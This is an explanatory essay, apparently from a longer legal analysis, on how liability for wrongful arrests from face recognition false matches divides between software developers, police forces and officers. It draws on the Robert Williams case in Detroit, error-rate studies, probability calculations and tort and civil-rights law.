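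Indirect discrimination does not require intent under British law, but knowledge can still affect the outcome. A police force that knew of a less harmful setting would find it harder to show that its own choice was proportionate. Knowledge may also affect compensation, because courts must consider other remedies first when indirect discrimination is unintentional. In *J H Walker Ltd v Hussain* (1996), an employer had banned holidays during a busy period that included the Muslim festival of Eid, and disciplined workers who took the day off. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that if an employer knew certain consequences would follow from its actions, a tribunal could infer that it wanted them. This reasoning is much closer to Justice Marshall's dissent in *Feeney* than to the majority's opinion. A police force could try to rebut the inference by pointing out that it lowered the threshold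 to get more leads.

Misfeasance in public office, a civil claim against officials who abuse their powers, would be much harder to prove. In *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000), the House of Lords held that an official who did not set out to injure anyone must have been at least reckless about both the harm and whether he was acting unlawfully. A chief constable who knew about the performance gap but honestly believed that human review made the searches lawful would not be liable for misfeasance.

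## How responsibility divides between developer, buyer and user

The police chiefs chose the threshold for the national database, but they did not train the software, photograph the burglar or arrest Alvi Choudhury. Dividing responsibility for a false match means working out who controlled each cause and what each party could expect the others to do.

### What causes the gap, and who controls each cause

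| Cause | Main effect | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | False positives | The developer |
| Lighting and exposure | False negatives, and some false positives | Whoever takes the picture, such as a shop or a licensing office |
| Threshold and gallery | False positives | The deployer, often starting from the developer's default |
| Blurred or partly hidden face in the probe | Both kinds of error | The operator, who can decline to search |
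| Missing checks after a match | Wrongful arrests | The operator, under the deployer's rules |

Very lopsided training data clearly does harm. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the extreme case of a network trained on images of only one Black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn to tell Black faces apart.

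It is much less clear that equal numbers of photographs produce equal accuracy. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam and colleagues found that a network trained only on African faces was less biased than one trained on a balanced mixture. Albiero and colleagues (2020) trained 42 networks on different proportions of men and women. The accuracy gap between the sexes was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, even though such software usually does better on men. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, write that balancing the training data "does not appear to be an effective lever".

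The developer can still be responsible despite these results, which suggest that equal numbers are the wrong target but confirm that the choice of photographs changes the gap. Counting photographs can also miss other differences. One well-known collection included equal numbers of white, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame.

Developers' own successive products give better evidence of what they can achieve. The Federation of American Scientists compared versions that companies had submitted to NIST over several years. Some companies had greatly reduced the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years, while at others it had stayed the same or grown. This makes it hard for the other companies to argue that nothing could be done, although the comparison does not show what the successful ones did.

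Cameras mainly affect false negatives. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) had 363 volunteers use 11 commercial systems for photographing faces, and measured how much light each person's skin reflected. People with darker skin took longer to use the systems and received lower scores when software compared their new photos with earlier ones. The effect was almost negligible for the most accurate system, so a buyer could have avoided most of it by choosing that system.

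Poor exposure can also harm light-skinned people. Pangelinan and colleagues studied mugshots of about 2,800 white women and 5,900 African American women. The white women had lower same-person scores, and many of their pictures were over-exposed. When the researchers selected pairs of pictures with similar or better lighting, the difference between the groups' scores shrank by up to 57.6%. This experiment is about missed matches, so it does not explain why the software confuses Black strangers with one another.

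Brightness may explain a little of that confusion. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports more false matches between strangers when both pictures are very dark or both are very bright, and fewer when one is dark and the other bright. The pictures of African Americans were darker on average. A police force that takes all its custody photographs with one badly set camera could therefore add to the false matches among the people it photographs.

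Researchers still disagree about whether dark skin itself causes false matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) criticises the claim in news reports that errors simply increase as skin gets darker, and lists studies with conflicting results. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), King states that his team confirmed a correlation between darker skin and false positives but could not show that skin tone alone was responsible. Facial structure may also play a part. A claimant can prove that a gap in error rates exists without settling this dispute, but the dispute may matter when the claimant tries to prove that the developer could have removed the gap.

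The developer and the buyer both control the match threshold, because the developer sets the default and the buyer can change it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software at its default threshold of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work, and that the mix of people in the mugshot gallery might explain the racial pattern. Police forces should read the instructions, but a developer that sells them software with a default of 80% can expect some of them to leave it there.

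### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for the theft. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face recognition match. Much of what follows comes from Williams's side, because the city settled before trial.

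Detroit police sent three stills from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police in March 2019. An analyst there chose one and cropped it. King, whom Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, estimates that the face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some products could work with 35 pixels between the eyes if everything else was nearly ideal. If the network required an image of 112 by 112 pixels, as many do, the picture supplied about 15% of those pixels and the software had to estimate the rest.

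The state police searched about 49 million photographs, including driving licences, with an algorithm from Rank One Computing and an older one from NEC. Neither search used a threshold that could have excluded weak candidates. Each returned 243 faces, the number it always gave when it returned any. The photograph from Williams's expired licence was ninth on Rank One's list. His current licence photograph was also in the database but was not on the list. NEC's list did not include him, though King doubts that an algorithm that old could do much with such a picture. A separate search of an FBI system returned nobody.

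The analyst picked Williams by eye. She recorded the image quality as "poor" and noted that the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline, among other features, were hidden or unclear. Her supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it. The report they sent to Detroit carried a prominent warning that it was only an investigative lead and gave no grounds for an arrest.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), a salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the shop did not want its employees to end up in court. Bussa instead arranged a photo line-up for a security contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective had told her that face recognition had produced a match. While Bussa stood nearby, she compared six photographs with a still she had brought and chose Williams.

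The complaint alleges that Bussa never checked where Williams had been, though Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time. Police had collected no fingerprints or DNA. They had a number plate from other thefts that Bussa attributed to the same man, but it had no connection to Williams. A magistrate approved Bussa's warrant request, which mentioned a face recognition "hit" and an identification, but not that the picture was poor or that the contractor had never seen the thief.

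In September 2019 the department stopped allowing face recognition for non-violent thefts, but it did not review the leads it already had. Officers arrested Williams in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the county prosecutor later apologised, saying the police investigation had not justified the charge, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. The police chief called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy".

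The performance gap's contribution is less clear. Because the search had no threshold, a picture of a white thief would also have returned 243 faces. A gap might have made it harder for the software to rank the real thief above other Black men, if he was in the database at all. The contractor was white, so the cross-race effect may also have made her less reliable. But the careless investigation is enough by itself to explain the arrest.

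### What Detroit agreed to change

The city paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The other terms are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce them for four years. The city admitted no liability.

Detroit police may now use face recognition only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, and only on still images. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a lead. The report must describe anything that makes the picture unreliable, and it goes to prosecutors if they bring charges. Officers may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition lead, or only on a lead and a line-up.

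The rules on line-ups would have stopped Bussa at two points, because only someone who saw the suspect in person may take part, and a supervisor must first confirm that there is other reliable evidence against the suspect. The officer who shows the photographs must also not know which one shows the suspect. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit arrests and warrants from 2017 to 2023 that followed face recognition leads.

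The agreement's terms thoroughly address mistakes by the deployer and the operator. The companies that supplied the software were not parties to the agreement, which leaves their algorithms unchanged.

### Three lawsuits of 2026

Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky cheque fraud case, spent time in jail in 2024 although he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith let his claim against Detective Ryan Kilmer proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. Meredith saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

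Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home, car and dog. Bank records eventually showed she had been over 1,200 miles away. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that the Fargo detective ran the facial recognition search on a photograph from the fraudster's fake identity card and did not disclose this, and that the department had no policy or training on the technology.

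Police arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon alleges in his lawsuit that the software found "a 93% match" from poor surveillance pictures, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026). An officer could easily mistake that similarity score for a 93% chance of guilt. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) calls him Richard and dates the arrest to 2023, while ABC News dates it to 2024.

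The lawsuits describe careless use of a match, which can put anyone in jail. None of the three cases is evidence of a racial gap, because the Federation of American Scientists describes the Tennessee grandmother as white and the news reports do not give Osorio's or Dillon's race.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests from face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. Three months later CBS News put the number at over a dozen. Calculating an error rate from either figure would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many innocent people they arrested without anyone discovering the cause. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it, and nobody has published how many were mistakes.

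A case can be hard to classify when the parties dispute whether face recognition was used. A woman named Crutchfield alleges that Detroit police arrested her because of face recognition. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the police deny running a search and say a number plate led them to her.

The racial pattern among the known cases fits the laboratory results, but it has other possible causes. Police may search for Black suspects more often, or hold more photographs of Black people. Several of the best-known cases come from Detroit, where roughly three-quarters of residents are Black. Lawyers who had already won a settlement there may also have been quicker to recognise the next case. Controlled tests are therefore much better evidence of a gap in accuracy than a list of arrests.

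### How much a match is worth

A performance gap also changes how far an officer should trust a match. If *m* is again the share of searches with the culprit in the gallery, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false positive rate, a returned match is right with probability

m × h / (m × h + (1 − m) × f)

Suppose that one search in ten has its target in the gallery and that the hit rate is 95%. With a false positive rate of 0.04%, as for white people in the British test of Cognitec's software, a match is right with probability 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.9 × 0.0004), or about 99.6%. With the 5.5% rate for Black people, the probability falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.9 × 0.055), or about 66%, but the officer's screen would show the same word, "match", in both cases.

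| Culprit is in the gallery | Match is right, at 0.04% | Match is right, at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of searches | 96% | 15% |
| 10% of searches | 99.6% | 66% |
| 50% of searches | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The answer depends heavily on *m* and on the size of the gallery. If the false positive rate in a huge database is close to 100%, a match leaves the chance at about 10%, the same as before the search.

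An officer could reply that 66% is enough for an arrest, because American law requires only "probable cause" and the Supreme Court has declined to give that a number. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court allowed police to arrest any of three men in a car containing cocaine. But the 66% assumes clear photographs and a known hit rate, and Bussa had a poor picture and a man in ninth place. Even if the thief had been on that list of 243, each face on it would have had, on average, only about a 0.4% chance of being his.

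Officers usually try to strengthen a match with a line-up, but this often adds less evidence than it seems to. If a witness would pick a guilty suspect half the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by five, which would raise a 66% chance of guilt to about 91%. But face recognition selects people because they look like the culprit. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the odds rise by only a quarter, and 66% becomes about 71%. Williams's lawyer Philip Mayor told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that police had in effect used a computer "to create a rigged lineup".

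An officer needs the error rates to make any of these calculations, and he depends on the developer and the deployer to measure them. An officer who treats a weak match as strong may therefore be less to blame if nobody told him how often the software was wrong. That would not excuse Bussa, who could see the picture for himself.

### Whether the officer's choice clears the developer

Developers can argue that their software only suggests a name and that an officer freely decides what to do with it. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system that produced Dillon's name, made the same argument when it told ABC News that liability "rests solely with any officer" who arrests someone based on a search result alone.

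Tort law sometimes lets a later act break the chain of causation. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) makes an exception when the likelihood of that act is what made the earlier conduct negligent. For example, someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground cannot escape liability by blaming the child who fires it. Similarly, if the danger of an inaccurate search product is that police will arrest the wrong person, the developer has a weak defence in arguing that the police made the arrest.

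How badly the later person behaves can still matter. In *Wright v Lodge* (1993), a driver left her broken-down car on an unlit English road in fog. A lorry travelling much too fast hit it and crossed into the opposite carriageway, where other vehicles ran into the lorry. The Court of Appeal made the car's driver pay 10% of the damages for her own passenger's injuries, but nothing for injuries on the other side, because it held that the lorry driver's recklessness was their sole legal cause. By analogy, a developer should expect an officer to give a match too much weight, but it has a better defence if the officer ignores obvious evidence against the match. Detroit police did so when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking by a woman who was not visibly pregnant.

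The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) suggests how to treat the developer. A state trooper argued that he was not responsible for a bad arrest because a judge had approved the warrant. The Court disagreed, since an arrest is the natural result of asking for a warrant. By the same reasoning, an officer's decision to make an arrest should not automatically protect the company whose product named the suspect. The comparison is closest when a vendor conceals its error rates, since the police are then as poorly informed as a magistrate who reads a misleading warrant request. A vendor that disclosed the accuracy gap between skin tones and advised a strict match threshold has a much stronger defense.

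### Over-trust as a foreseeable mistake

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described it in 1999, long before the arrests in Detroit. Participants in their simulated flight task knew that their instruments were completely reliable and that their computer aid could be wrong. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

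In later experiments with faces, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with an on-screen label that already gave an answer. Most labels were right, but accuracy fell in all three experiments when a label was wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that such labels made people more willing to call a pair a match without making them any worse at seeing differences. The effect was the same whether volunteers believed a computer or a human had supplied the label. People may therefore be deferring to any earlier decision, not just a machine's, but a developer can foresee the result either way.

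People also do badly when they check a list of candidates without any label. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested students on lists generated by a passport system, and the students made errors more than half the time for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Highly trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, so training can help, though experience alone apparently does not.

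These were laboratory tasks or passport checks, whereas a detective has weeks to look for other evidence, which ought to make him more reliable than a volunteer with two photographs. That safeguard depends on the rest of the investigation, and the case files suggest that some officers skip it once they have a name. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the person the victim had described.

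### Warnings that a match is only a lead

Most systems come with a warning to treat a match only as a lead. In a letter to the state's police, the ACLU of Maryland points out that officers had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. Detroit's policy included one when its officers arrested Woodruff in 2023, three years after they arrested Williams.

The known cases in which officers ignored warnings show that vendors and police forces can no longer assume that officers will obey them. These cases do not show that warnings are useless, because when a warning prevents a wrongful arrest, the case never becomes known.

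In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), Massachusetts's highest court set out a sensible rule of American product law: a designer cannot escape liability merely by warning of a serious danger that a slight design change would remove. A refuse collector had lost part of his leg to the compactor on a refuse truck, and the manufacturer argued that the danger was obvious. A facial recognition vendor can make such changes fairly easily. Its software could reject a face with 17 pixels between the eyes, return no candidate who scores below a strict threshold, or display the error rate for comparable pictures beside each candidate. King notes that commercial systems usually include an image-quality filter, which the customer can switch off.

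The value of a police force's rule depends on how the force enforces it. In the complaint, Osorio accepts that the detective's department had a sound policy, which puts most of the blame on the detective. Lipps alleges that Fargo had neither a policy nor training, which would make the city much more responsible. Detroit's settlement goes further than a warning because two commanding officers must now approve an arrest in writing, and a detective can overlook a warning in capital letters more easily than a missing signature.

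### Why people sue the police and seldom the vendor

The letter from the ACLU of Maryland lists six lawsuits over wrongful arrests. The first-named defendant is a city or a public official in five of them and EssilorLuxottica, an eyewear company, in the sixth. None of the six case titles names a developer of face recognition software.

Claimants sue the police rather than the software company mainly because of the law they use. Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871, lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while using state authority, and courts can order the losing side to pay a successful claimant's legal fees. An officer with a warrant clearly uses state authority, but a company that sells software to the police usually does not. A claim against the company would normally have to rest on negligence or product liability, which seldom compensate people for a night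 in a cell.

Causation is also easier to prove against the police. Williams could point to specific steps that Bussa failed to take. To win against Rank One, he would probably have had to show that better training photographs would have kept him off a list with 243 places and no threshold. Rank One knew about the underlying problem, because its co-founder Brendan Klare had led the 2012 study, but that does not prove it handled the problem carelessly. More than one supplier was also involved, since a third company, DataWorks Plus, had combined the two algorithms into one product.

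Suing a city is also difficult because, under section 1983, it is not automatically liable for its officers' mistakes. The claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989). A well-publicised wrongful arrest makes indifference easier to prove in later cases. BridgeDetroit counts at least three lawsuits against Detroit over misidentification since 2017.

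The pattern of lawsuits mostly reflects whom the law makes it practical to sue, so it is weak evidence about who is at fault. It also leaves developers with little financial reason to reduce the accuracy gap unless their customers demand it.

### Dividing the fault

When several people carelessly cause one injury, English law usually lets the victim recover full damages from any one of them. That defendant can then ask a court to make the others contribute a "just and equitable" share, which depends on how much each contributed to the damage and how blameworthy each was. Many American states have moved away from full recovery from a single defendant. In most injury cases in Michigan, each defendant pays only its own percentage, and a jury may assign part of the fault to someone who was not sued. A claimant who does not sue the vendor can therefore lose the vendor's share.

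Choosing the percentages is difficult because each party could often have prevented the harm alone. Suppose that a system leads to 10 wrongful arrests a year when nobody takes care. On its own, better training by the developer would prevent 8 of them, a stricter threshold set by the buyer would prevent 5, and proper checks by officers would prevent 9. These add up to 22, more than twice the number of arrests.

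In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Friedenberg and Halpern proposed dividing blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. In a simplified version that ignores costs, one imagines the three parties starting to take care one at a time and counts how many further arrests each prevents. These counts depend on the order, so one averages them over all six possible orders.

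| Party | Arrests prevented if first | Arrests prevented if last | Average | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 36% |
| Police force | 5 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 20% |
| Officers | 9 | 0.9 | 4.35 | 44% |

A developer that blames the officers is in effect quoting the 0.4, which assumes everyone else does their job, while a claimant's lawyer would quote the 8. The average is a reasonable compromise when nobody took care, but it measures only how much harm each party could have prevented. A police force that knew about the gap and still kept a low threshold should bear more than 20%, and a developer that clearly warned the force should bear less than 36%.

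In England a chief constable is legally responsible for wrongs that officers commit on duty, so the police would pay the shares in both lower rows, or 64%. They could recover the remaining 36% from the developer only if it would have been liable to the arrested man for the same damage. It probably would not have been if the only damage was ten hours in a cell. The police would then have to rely on their contract with the developer, and if they had accepted a disclaimer like the one Rite Aid's first supplier used, they would pay the whole amount.
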